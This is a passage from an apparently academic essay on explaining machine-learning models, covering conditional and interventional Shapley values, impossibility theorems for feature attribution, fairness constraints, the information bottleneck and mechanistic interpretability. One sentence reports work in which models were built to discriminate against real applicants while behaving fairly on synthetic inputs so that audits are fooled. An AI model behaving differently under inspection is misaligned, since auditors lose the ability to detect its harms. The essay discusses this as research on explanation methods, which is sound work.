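Shapley values also depend on which output we choose to explain. If we attribute the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the comparison with the first baseline gives 0 for income and −1 for debt. Our applicant's higher income raised the score but was never enough to change the decision.

### A feature the model never uses

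With a single baseline applicant, that applicant's value replaces a missing one. Most Shapley methods instead average over many people, in one of two ways. The conditional version averages over people who share the known values, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The interventional version, also called marginal, keeps the known values fixed and draws the others from their usual distribution, even if the resulting combination is unlikely.

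A simpler model shows the difference. Let x1 now be 1 if an applicant has a job and 0 otherwise, and let x3 be 1 if they have a credit card and 0 otherwise. The model outputs x1 and never uses x3. Half of all applicants have a job, half have a card, and x3 equals x1 for 90% of them. The applicant has both, so the output is 1.

| Known features | Conditional expectation | Interventional expectation |
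|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Job | 1 | 1 |
| Card | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Job and card | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, the job adds 0.5 if we introduce it first and 0.1 if we introduce it second, for an average of 0.3. The card adds 0.4 if we introduce it first and 0 if second, for an average of 0.2. In the interventional version, the job gets 0.5 and the card gets 0.

Salmon's model would leave the card out of the explanation. The probability of approval is 0.9 for people with a card, but 1 for people with a job, whether or not they have a card, so the job screens off the card. The conditional Shapley value still credits the card because in half of the orders we learn about the card before the job. The Shapley value measures statistical relevance, but it doesn't apply Salmon's test for which relevant factors explain the outcome.

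If the card always matched the job, Salmon's test would fail too, because dividing people by job or by card would produce the same groups and neither feature would screen off the other. The conditional values would be 0.25 each, as they would be for a model that used only the card. No statistics about real applicants could show which feature the model uses. An engineer could find out by entering a job without a card, a combination that never occurs among real applicants.

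### Which version is right?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the case of perfect correlation to prove that a feature can have a nonzero conditional Shapley value even when the model doesn't depend on it. They argue for the interventional version by distinguishing a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. The real features may influence one another, but changing one input doesn't change the others. The interventional expectation is therefore the average result of an intervention on the model's inputs.

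Lundberg and Lee, who popularized Shapley values in 2017 with their tool SHAP, defined SHAP values conditionally and used the interventional calculation as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues reversed this usual justification for SHAP by arguing that the interventional calculation was correct, rather than the conditional definition.

They also tested both versions on linear models, where they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. The interventional values were closer to this contribution. But this definition assumes that an unused feature should get zero, so the experiment can't show whether it should.

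Kumar and colleagues describe the case for giving credit to a feature the model does not use. In redlining, a lender uses neighborhood as a stand-in for race, so a model can discriminate without ever receiving anyone's race. A conditional Shapley value for race can help an auditor detect this, while the interventional value would be zero.

But they find serious problems with both versions. Conditional values depend on which features we include. Suppose a bank approves only people with a job and a guarantor, and that half of applicants have a job and, independently, half have a guarantor. For an applicant with both, each feature has a conditional value of 0.375. If we add a third feature that always matches the guarantor, the job's value rises to about 0.417, and the guarantor and its copy get about 0.167 each. The bank's decisions haven't changed, but the job now seems more important than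 the guarantor.

Interventional values depend on the model's output for combinations of inputs that may not appear in its training data. If the bank's form listed income, debt and surplus, the calculation would include invented applicants whose surplus didn't equal their income minus their debt. Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminated against real applicants but behaved differently on invented ones, so the explanations made the models look fair.

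*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) proposes choosing between the versions according to the application. This seems right for the redlining auditor and an engineer looking for a bug, who want to know different things. But only the interventional version addresses which inputs made this model produce this output. An engineer may reasonably want to know how the model treats strange inputs, though its behavior on them may have little to do with how it treats real applicants.

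### Causes outside the model

Heskes and colleagues accept that attributions should be causal, but want those attributions to include causes in the world. They give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature. Interventional Shapley values give the same explanation for two 13-degree days, one in fall and one in winter. These values omit that 13 degrees is warm for winter and that the season influences rentals through the temperature.

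Their causal Shapley values are based on how the prediction would change if someone changed a feature in the world, including through any effects on the other features. In the job example, getting a credit card doesn't lead to a job, so x3 gets 0. If x3 instead recorded whether someone had completed a training course, and the course led to a job, with the same 90% agreement between the two, x3 would get 0.2. The statistics and the model are the same in both cases, so neither conditional nor interventional values can distinguish them.

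This approach requires someone to know the causal structure, which is also what makes it difficult to advise applicants. Credit can also be shared along a causal chain in different ways. An alternative method always introduces causes before their effects, which would give the training course 0.4 and the job only 0.1.

The training course may be more useful for a person to know about, but it could mislead an auditor of the model, because the model would make the same decision about someone who got the job without the course.

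### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision. One of their examples amounts to a bank that approves people with a job and either a guarantor or savings. For someone with savings but no job or guarantor, having no job guarantees refusal by itself, so the other two features are irrelevant. Yet with every combination equally likely, the Shapley values are −0.417 for the job, −0.042 for the guarantor and +0.083 for the savings.

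In another example, with four features, the irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. Such cases provably exist for any number of features from four upward. All combinations of feature values are equally likely, so the features are independent, and switching between the conditional and interventional versions of Shapley values doesn't help.

The proof shows only that these cases are possible. For one type of error, in which a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of zero, it guarantees that the error occurs in at least 14 of the about 4.3 billion functions of five features. This is a loose lower bound, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports that misleading values occurred rather often in a search of Boolean classifiers, which have only yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

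A defender of Shapley values can reply that the two methods answer different questions. If we didn't know whether the person had a job, learning about their savings would raise the chance of approval from 37.5% to 50%, and the value of +0.083 correctly reflects this. But the person asked why the bank refused them, and the value doesn't answer that question, because their savings had nothing to do with the refusal.

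### What an attribution can't tell the applicant

A feature can have a positive Shapley value even when increasing it would lower the model's output, although people often read a positive attribution as a sign that the output would rise. Kumar and colleagues give an example with one input x, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, so the Shapley value is 2, but increasing x to 2 would lower the output to 1. The model g(x) = 2x also has an average output of 0 and a Shapley value of 2 at x = 1, so the attribution can't distinguish it from f, even though the same increase in x would raise its output to 4.

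*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features. Interventional Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the input. Conditional Shapley values aren't linear in this sense when features are correlated, because they can credit a feature whose function is zero.

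Suppose someone uses a feature's attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behavior near an input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models that fit the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the lowest among models that fit the second. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

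Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin already gets 50% on both, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The proof works because we can choose any behavior for the model near the applicant, then adjust the model elsewhere until the attribution has any value we like. This requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such adjustments, such as ReLU networks, and a baseline that includes cases outside the applicant's neighborhood.

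Shapley values satisfy completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that these properties don't make them informative about local behavior. This result is narrower than some summaries suggest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Methods outside the theorem's scope can do better. For example, the gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes.

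It also doesn't apply if we know the model is linear. Dividing our applicant's attribution of −3 for debt by the 3 units between their debt and the baseline gives −1, which is exactly the effect of one more unit of debt.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical cases, because a worst-case guarantee may reveal little about ordinary models. For one simple family of curves, the attribution's sign disagreed with the direction of the effect at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting which features mattered. Simpler local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

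They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs. For our applicant, this could mean computing the score at several levels of debt, which would directly answer Woodward's what-if questions. An interventional Shapley value also starts from the results of interventions, but it averages them into a single number, and nobody can recover the separate answers from it.

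### Shapley values in 2026

Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional version the most common. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional version has become standard and doesn't consider the interventional one. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for tree-based models, use the interventional version by default.

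Computing Shapley values adds uncertainty. Thirty features can form more than a billion sets, so most tools estimate the values from a sample of them. Conditional Shapley values also require estimates of how the features depend on one another.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they propose a checklist of ten items for researchers to report. Attribution methods often give different results for the same output, and the checklist would at least show when they are measuring different things. If a bank tells an applicant only that a credit card contributed 0.2 to an approval, the applicant can't tell whether the model used the card at all.

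## Can mathematics explain a network's behavior without citing causes?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher describe the operations in their mammogram network as causal processes and the signals between its units as causal interactions. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) replies that a network is an abstract mathematical object, so strictly speaking it contains no causes. Páez also regards networks as mathematical objects, which makes talk of causes inside them an analogy at best.

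Running a network on a computer is a causal process, but Buijsman gives two reasons for setting the causes aside. First, textbooks present machine learning as fitting a function to examples, and researchers want to understand that function. Second, a network is software, which many philosophers regard as a specification rather than as any particular copy. On that view, a bank that runs loan network A on a thousand computers has only one network.

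The second reason is better. If a network were only the function it computes, networks A and B would be the same network, and nobody could ask how each reaches its scores. A specification can include steps, so A and B can be different specifications of the same function.

The dispute matters most when a computer breaks down. Suppose a memory fault changes the surplus unit's value from 1 to 3 (from 01 to 11 in binary), and the bank approves an applicant it should have refused. As a mathematical object, network A still gives this applicant a score of 1, so it can't explain the approval, and we have to cite causes in that particular computer. Buijsman notes that when there are no bugs or faults, every running copy gives the same answers as the abstract network.

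The dispute also affects which accounts of explanation apply. Salmon's account requires physical processes, so on Buijsman's view it can't apply directly to a network. The unificationist account needs no change, because deriving many facts from few patterns doesn't require causes. Woodward's account needs a substitute for causation, and Buijsman proposes counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output would have been different if the input had been. He argues that changes to a network satisfy all of Woodward's conditions on interventions once we remove the word "cause" from them. A mechanistic account could replace "activities" with "operations", but Buijsman thinks it might then differ little from Woodward's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who define mechanistic interpretability by its causal explanations, would have to reword their definition similarly.

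Counterfactuals are awkward in pure mathematics because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Some philosophers make sense of them by comparing impossible worlds, but this is rarely necessary for networks. We can check "With an income of 6, the score would have been 2" by evaluating the same function at another input. Forcing a unit to a new value defines a slightly different network, which we can also run. Whether we call the explanation causal or mathematical therefore changes how we describe most interpretability experiments, but not their results.

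### Explanation by constraint

Some explanations don't appear to cite causes. The philosopher Marc Lange discusses a mother who tries to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 isn't divisible by 3. No way of handing them out would work, even if the laws of physics were different. Lange calls this an explanation by constraint. It shows that the outcome had to happen, with a stronger necessity than any causal law provides.

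The loan network has a similar constraint. If our applicant's income and debt both rise by 20,000 euros, to 7 and 6, the score is still 1. Adding the same sum to both can never change a decision, because (x1 + c) − (x2 + c) = x1 − x2.

This explanation does not depend on the network's mechanism. In networks A and B, the two increases cancel when a hidden unit adds its weighted inputs, so no hidden unit changes its output. A third network could compute ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), with one hidden unit for income and another for debt. Both units' outputs would rise by 2, and the increases would cancel only at the network's output. A causal-mechanical explanation would have to describe the third network differently from A and B, but the constraint applies to all three and to any larger network that computes the same function.

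However, the constraint doesn't explain why training produced a function that depends only on the difference. It also doesn't explain why the bank refused our applicant, since it applies equally to people the bank approves.

In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, Rabiza (2026) argues that networks are getting harder to take apart as they grow more complex, and looks for another alternative. A topological explanation cites the overall pattern of connections in a system. The classic example is Königsberg, where no walk could cross each of the seven bridges exactly once because of how the bridges connected the parts of the city.

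### Why a bank can't equalize every error rate

Buijsman's clearest example of a constraint in machine learning is a fairness theorem that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016. Suppose more women than men carry a disease, and a test estimates each person's risk. Except in special cases, the test must have at least one of three flaws: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, its average estimate is higher for healthy people of one sex than for healthy people of the other, or its average estimate is higher for carriers of one sex than for carriers of the other.

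Yes-or-no decisions have a similar problem. Suppose a bank refuses applicants it predicts will default. In group 1, half of the applicants would default, and in group 2, a fifth would. In both groups, 80% of the people the bank refuses would have defaulted (its precision), and the bank approves 20% of those who would default.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
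| Would default, and the bank refuses them | 400 | 160 |
| All refusals | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay, but the bank refuses them | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The bank therefore refuses creditworthy people four times as often in group 1. If p is the share of a group who would default, the general formula is

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

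When precision and miss rates are equal across groups, false-positive rates can be equal only if the groups default equally often, the bank makes no false-positive errors, or it catches no defaulters. This holds whether a neural network or a loan officer makes the decisions, so an auditor who asks why the bank hasn't equalized all three rates doesn't need to look inside the network.

The auditor might also ask why the bank equalized precision rather than false-positive rates. The formula doesn't explain that choice, which depends on how the bank trained and used its model. Nor does it justify the size of the gap. With a precision of 95% and a miss rate of 5%, the false-positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. The ratio would still be four to one, but far fewer creditworthy people would be refused.

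### Räz's theorem

*Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (Räz 2022) takes a mathematical approach to a harder question, how deep networks learn to generalize. It starts from Salmon's homogeneous partitions, which divide cases into groups with different probabilities of an outcome, where splitting a group by any further factor would not change its probability. Räz proves that these partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics.

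A statistic is any quantity we can calculate from the data. It is sufficient for an outcome if, once we know its value, the rest of the data makes no difference to the outcome's probability. A sufficient statistic is minimal if we can calculate it from every other sufficient statistic, so it leaves out as much as possible. For the bank's decision, an applicant's surplus is sufficient but not minimal, because we only need to know whether it is at least 2.

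The two definitions match closely. If no further factor can usefully split the groups, knowing someone's group is sufficient. If the groups all have different probabilities, merging any of them would lose information, so the division is minimal.

Räz connects this result with neural networks through the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999. It looks for a representation T of the input X that minimizes

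I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where Y is the outcome we want to predict. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The first term penalizes keeping information about the input, and the second rewards keeping information about the outcome. The number β sets the balance between them.

Suppose incomes and debts are whole numbers from 0 to 10, with all 121 combinations equally likely. The table compares four representations of an applicant, with β = 2.

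| Representation | Bits about the input | Bits about the decision | Value to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 6.92 | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| Income minus debt | 4.17 | 0.95 | 2.3 |
| Whether the difference is at least 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −1.0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimal sufficient statistic has the lowest value. If β were less than 1, keeping nothing would be better. The information bottleneck is more general than minimal sufficiency because it can also give up some accuracy for a shorter representation. Räz describes the resulting explanations as "general, mathematical, and subcausal".

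### Does compression explain generalization?

The theorem leaves open whether training produces such representations. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that it does, in two phases. First, a network's layers gain information about both the input and the correct output. Then they lose information about the input while keeping what is needed to predict the output. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that this second phase, compression, is why deep networks generalize well, and that it results from the randomness of training on small samples of the data.

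Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested these claims and found that none held in general. The original networks used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the compression with tanh, but it disappeared when they switched the hidden layers to ReLU.

They traced the difference to the way researchers measure information. Activations vary continuously, so without added noise the mutual information between a layer and its input is generally infinite. To get a finite number, researchers sort the activations into bins. As a tanh unit's weights grow during training, almost all its outputs end up close to −1 or 1 and fall into just two bins, which can hold only about 1 bit of information. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its positive values spread over more bins.

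The bins are not part of the network, so two networks that compute the same function can have different mutual information. For example, multiplying the input weights of network A's surplus unit by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves every score unchanged. But the unit's outputs now range from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, so they occupy about ten times as many bins of the same width.

Saxe and colleagues also found that tanh networks trained on less data compressed without generalizing well, while ReLU networks and simpler networks with no nonlinear function generalized well without compressing. Training on all the data at every step, which removes the randomness, produced about the same compression. Their results did support one part of the original idea, because a network lost information about irrelevant inputs during training when 70 of its 100 inputs were irrelevant to the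 task. But it lost this information while it was learning about the relevant inputs, not in a later phase, and its total information about the input still rose.

Later studies disagree about when compression occurs. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adapted the measurement to each network's activations and found compression even in networks without saturating activation functions such as tanh. Only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalization. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh.

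A disputed theory may turn out to be true, but until it is shown to be true it is at best what Hempel and Oppenheim called a potential explanation. The doubtful premise here is that training drives networks toward the bottleneck's optimum and that this is why they generalize. Räz's theorem is not in doubt, since it concerns probabilities and not training. Buijsman presents the theory as an explanation by constraint, because the trade-off between compression and prediction applies to every learning method. He adds that deep networks would have overfitted much more without the compression phase, but the ReLU networks that generalized well without compressing are evidence against this counterfactual. The trade-off may be unavoidable, but that doesn't explain why a particular network ends up at a good point on it.

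Recent work has revived the theory in modified forms. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the quantities using synergy, the extra predictive power gained by considering inputs together, and reports compression phases in many cases where the standard theory finds none. The revision may be an improvement, but finding compression under a new definition doesn't confirm the original explanation.

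*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) measured information in language models on 10,000 web texts. Models with 7 and 32 billion parameters first gained information about the following text, then slowly compressed their input. A model with 1 billion parameters gained the information but did not compress its input. Across 47 fully trained models, those that kept less information about the input for each bit about the output tended to score higher on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

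The models also differ in training data and methods, so a correlation across them can't show that compression caused the higher scores. Conklin and colleagues also measured information differently from earlier studies, by comparing the directions of activations with randomly chosen directions. They held the texts constant to compare models, and don't claim to measure the true amount of information. Like bins, the random directions are not part of the network. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also gives a reason to expect limited compression. Language models have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged and tend to preserve information.

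Simon and colleagues propose a different kind of theory, called learning mechanics. Researchers know the exact equations that update a network's weights, so they could try to derive its behavior from them, much as physicists derive motion from forces. So far this works best in simplified cases, such as networks with no nonlinear function, where mathematicians can describe the whole course of learning. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the current understanding of deep learning "remains primitive" and that networks generalize better than classical theory can explain. Learning mechanics explains parts of training and offers a plan for explaining more, but it does not yet explain in general why large networks generalize.

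### Equations run both ways

Any mathematical account has trouble with the asymmetry of explanation, because an equation has no built-in direction. A network's training data help explain the network, but the network doesn't explain the data, even though people can sometimes work backward from the network to the data.

One proposed solution is that only the explanatory direction gives a definite answer. An income of 5 and a debt of 4 fix the score at 1, but a score of 1 fits many combinations of income and debt. Lange objects that this difference disappears once we fill in enough detail. If three children each got 7 strawberries and 2 were left over, there must have been 23. Buijsman adds that algorithms for finding counterfactual explanations also remove the difference. By Euclidean distance, the nearest application with a score of 2 has an income of 5.5 and a debt of 3.5. "If the score had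 been 2, the income would have been 5.5" is therefore as definite as any forward counterfactual, but the score still doesn't explain the income.

Buijsman's own solution relies on the order of execution. Any computer that runs the network must have the inputs before it can calculate the score, and changing the score partway through the run doesn't change the inputs. Training also has an order, from the data through the optimization procedure to the finished network.

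Order in time isn't enough, though. A computer might calculate network A's shortfall unit before its surplus unit, but the shortfall wouldn't explain the surplus. The direction of explanation depends on which values the program uses to calculate which others, as Buijsman also says. A different program could calculate the score first and then add the shortfall to get the surplus, and in that program the score would help explain the surplus. The same equations hold in both programs, so they can't determine the direction.

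This solution brings Buijsman closer to Erasmus and colleagues than their disagreement suggests. He allows that the direction may come from the causal order in physical copies of the network. If so, an explanation of a network's output depends on causes even if it doesn't cite them.

The order of execution doesn't help with constraints, because they don't describe a procedure. In the fairness example, we derived unequal false-positive rates from equal precision and equal miss rates. We could also start with a false-positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups, and derive a precision of 80% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. Each rate summarizes the same decisions and outcomes, so we can calculate them in any order. The formula doesn't show whether unequal false-positive rates explain unequal precision or the other way around.

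Some philosophers hope to find a single source for the direction of explanation in all such cases. One proposal is that simpler concepts explain more complex ones. Buijsman replies that this doesn't fit networks, which may predict a simple quantity from complicated measurements. He concludes, as Lange does, that different kinds of non-causal explanation get their direction from different sources.

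That may be right, but it provides no test for new cases, and the loan network's constraint shows why we need one. We explained why adding the same sum to income and debt never changes a decision by saying that the decision depends only on their difference. But the derivation also works in reverse. If two applicants have the same difference, we can get from one applicant's figures to the other's by raising or lowering both figures by the same sum. So if such changes never affect a decision, the decision must depend only on the difference. The two statements are equivalent, and the mathematics doesn't determine which explains the other.

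## Is the explanation in the network or in the account given of it?

If one of two equivalent statements explains the other, something besides the mathematics must make it so. On the ontic conception of explanation, some facts explain others whether or not anyone states them. On the epistemic conception, people explain things by using statements, diagrams and models to make them intelligible.

In *Scientific Explanation*, Salmon contrasted the epistemic and ontic conceptions with a modal one, on which an explanation shows that something had to happen, as Lange's constraints do. He counted Hempel's account as epistemic because Hempel's arguments show that an event was to be expected. Salmon defended an ontic account, in which an explanation shows how an event fits into the world's causal patterns. The conceptions can diverge even in a deterministic network, although Salmon thought that they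 hardly differ in a fully deterministic world and diverge sharply only for events that involve real chance. For example, we can deduce an income of 5 from the applicant's score and debt, so the income was to be expected, but neither the score nor the debt produced it.

### Four uses of one word

Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, distinguishes four uses of "explain". A teacher explains the action potential, the electrical signal of a nerve cell, to a class. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains it. So do Hodgkin and Huxley's equations and, in a slightly strained sense, a student's mental picture. These senses differ, since it would be odd to say that the teacher and the ions explain the signal. Only the flow of ions doesn't depend on anyone describing or picturing the signal. In this ontic sense, Craver argues, an explanation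 is part of the world, so it can't be true or false, or good or bad.

For Craver, a text or model can still convey an explanation if it correctly describes the relevant part of the world, but a true description can leave that part out. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations accurately described how easily ions cross the membrane during a signal, but they didn't explain how the membrane changes. Biologists explained the change only after they discovered channels that open and close with the voltage. Similarly, "the score is income minus debt" doesn't explain how network A reaches its scores.

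Craver also appeals to ordinary speech. People say that some phenomena have explanations nobody will ever find, which makes little sense if explanations are texts or thoughts. This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone with an epistemic view can say instead that the phenomena have undiscovered causes, without giving up that view.

William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen take the epistemic side, calling explanation "essentially a cognitive activity". Cory Wright denies that things like biochemical pathways can explain anything. Bechtel notes that a cause may be gone by the time anyone explains its effect. The surplus unit's value of 1, for example, may disappear from the computer's memory long before the applicant opens the refusal letter. Like Craver, Bechtel still requires researchers to match the operations they propose to real parts.

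In *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016), Alisa Bokulich goes further and argues that even the explanandum, the thing to be explained, is in the first instance a representation. The loan example gives this some support, because the shortfall unit helps explain network A's output if we describe that output as a score but not if we describe it as a refusal. An ontic theorist can reply that once people have chosen what to explain, facts about the network determine what explains it.

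Phyllis Illari proposes combining the two conceptions by asking what makes an explanation good, rather than what an explanation is. A good mechanistic explanation must describe the actual parts, activities and organization behind the phenomenon, and scientists must be able to understand, use and communicate it. Illari gives neither requirement priority, because every argument for doing so assumes a view of what explanations are for. Craver and Bechtel could both accept this proposal, but it doesn't help researchers choose between the requirements when they conflict, as they often do with large networks.

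### Is every network already explained?

On a strong ontic view, the explanation of a network's output is whatever in the network produced it, so every output has an explanation as soon as it exists. This would support Erasmus and colleagues' thesis that complexity never makes a network less explainable, but they reject the argument because people who call for explainable AI are asking for texts that researchers can write and others can read. Páez, who disagrees with them about almost everything else, calls the same claim trivial.

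Critics of the ontic conception are right that it doesn't answer a call for explainable AI, but Craver's version provides something against which a text can be judged right or wrong. Erasmus and colleagues rely on this when they hold that a text is an explanation because it accurately maps onto the world, not because it helps anyone understand.

Whether an explanation exists is also separate from whether anyone can find it. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) sorts XAI methods by what their developers assume about both. It adds that an explanation might be knowable in principle but still too complex for people to understand.

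### Explanations waiting inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a bolder claim than Craver's. They argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations of their own behavior, which researchers can extract. They contrast this with treating a network as an oracle, whose predictions we can trust only because of its track record. In their view, the reason for a prediction lies in the network's internal mechanisms. They call the target the "ur-explanation", an idealized explanation of the network's behavior in terms of the structures it has learned.

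This target lets them define explanatory faithfulness as a match between an explanation's intermediate steps and the network's activations. "The score is surplus minus shortfall" passes perfectly for network A. So does the backward derivation, which calculates the score first and then adds the shortfall to get the surplus, because all its values are correct. The definition needs to include a requirement they state elsewhere in the paper, that the explanation's causal structure match the network's at each stage. This requirement rules out the backward derivation.

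They then define mechanistic interpretability by four properties of the explanations it seeks. The table gives an example that lacks each property.

| Property | Meaning | An explanation that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network, not the larger system that uses it. | The bank refused the loan because its cutoff is 2. |
| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist. | Network A adds 10 to the difference and then subtracts it. |
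| Causal-mechanistic | It goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. | The score is 1 because scores always equal income minus debt. |
| Falsifiable | Evidence could show that it is wrong. | The network somehow weighs up the applicant's situation. |

The model-level requirement excludes steps outside the network that help determine the system's final output. Network A produces a score, and the bank's cutoff turns the score into a refusal. Similarly, a language model produces probabilities for the next token, and other software picks one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining the network alone may not be enough when the system around it includes tools, repeated sampling or several models.

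The definition also uses "ontic" differently from Craver. A piece of the world that "just is" can't be falsified, so the definition must be about statements that refer to real things. But the implicit explanations inside the network are ontic in Craver's sense. Readers can easily confuse the two senses and conclude that a network already holds something like a finished statement that researchers only have to read out.

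### Does computing something amount to explaining it?

If a network contained an implicit explanation of its outputs just because some process in it produces them, every physical system would contain an explanation of its results. The sun and a flagpole produce a shadow, but we wouldn't normally say that the flagpole contains an implicit explanation of the shadow.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi can answer that networks, unlike flagpoles, contain representations. They adopt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding: an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information, and if the activation can misrepresent the property. The surplus unit meets all three. Its value tracks how far income exceeds debt, removing it changes scores, and if we copy in a value of 7 from another applicant, the network scores our applicant as if the surplus were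 7.

But the surplus unit represents something about the applicant, not about network A. A network could contain a good theory of loan applicants and no account of how it applies that theory. Claude could add 36 and 59, for example, but its explanation, that it carried the 1, didn't match the computation researchers found.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi may use the word "implicit" to concede this. If so, to say that a network contains an explanation is to say that it computes an output and that the computation has a structure someone could describe briefly. They do tie their claim to networks that generalize. A network that has merely memorized its answers also computes them, as network A does, but may have no such structure.

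Ayonrinde and Jaburi also grant that the complete record of a network's computation on an input is always available as an explanation. It proves that this input leads to this output, and it matches every activation. They call it the "straightforward explanation" and say that it usually isn't a good one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Faithfulness therefore can't be the only goal, and the other requirements, concision and illumination, concern the people who will read the explanation.

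### An argument from success

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the claim that the implicit explanations are real by adapting Hilary Putnam's argument that it would be a miracle for our best scientific theories to predict so well if they were far from the truth. Likewise, they argue, it would be a miracle if networks predicted new cases so well without representing real features of the world. They apply the same reasoning to researchers' explanations. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

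*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) examines a similar inference from a faithful explanation of a reliable model to a claim about the world. This inference needs care. If people with a credit card nearly always have a job, for example, a network could predict repayment well from the card alone. A faithful explanation would show that the network relies on the card, but it wouldn't follow that cards make people repay.

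The second application is stronger, because researchers can check every layer and intervene wherever they like. How strongly success supports an explanation still depends on how they found it. When a computer search found an alignment that made Pythia-1b appear to follow an absurd grammar rule, its success was unsurprising, because it had many alignments to choose from. Success is at most evidence that a particular explanation is roughly right. Another might be right as well, so success does not establish Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conclusion that only one explanation is correct.

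### Must an explanation be partly wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would duplicate the model. Nobody would then need the original, and it must have been interpretable all along. An explanation of a true black box therefore has to be wrong for some inputs. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong, Rudin argues, people can trust neither the explanations nor the model.

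Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Some explanations aren't models, and they can leave things out without being inaccurate.

| Statement about network A | What it leaves out | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The score is income minus debt. | Both hidden units | Nothing |
| More debt never raises the score. | The size of the effect, and income | Nothing |
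| The bank refuses incomes below 6 and approves the rest. | Debt | 24% of decisions |
| The network adds 10 to the difference and then subtracts it. | Both hidden units | The steps, but no scores |

The statement about more debt is entirely true, but the bank couldn't use it in place of the network because it doesn't give anyone a score. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A large tree may be too big to take in, but the path one case followed explains the prediction for that case. The path omits every other branch but contains no errors.

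The subtraction rule is the kind of case Rudin allows for, since the bank could use it instead of the network. But the rule isn't identical to network A, because it is equally true of network B. An omission becomes an error only when someone claims too much, for example by saying, falsely, that network A calculates the difference in a single unit.

Omissions can still be serious. Craver wants an explanatory text to include all the relevant factors and no others, and "more debt never raises the score" doesn't explain why our applicant's debt of 4 was too much. But an omission can be fixed by adding to the account, without retracting anything as an error would require. Attribution graphs distinguish omissions from errors when they include error terms, which mark where the substitute model fails to match the original.

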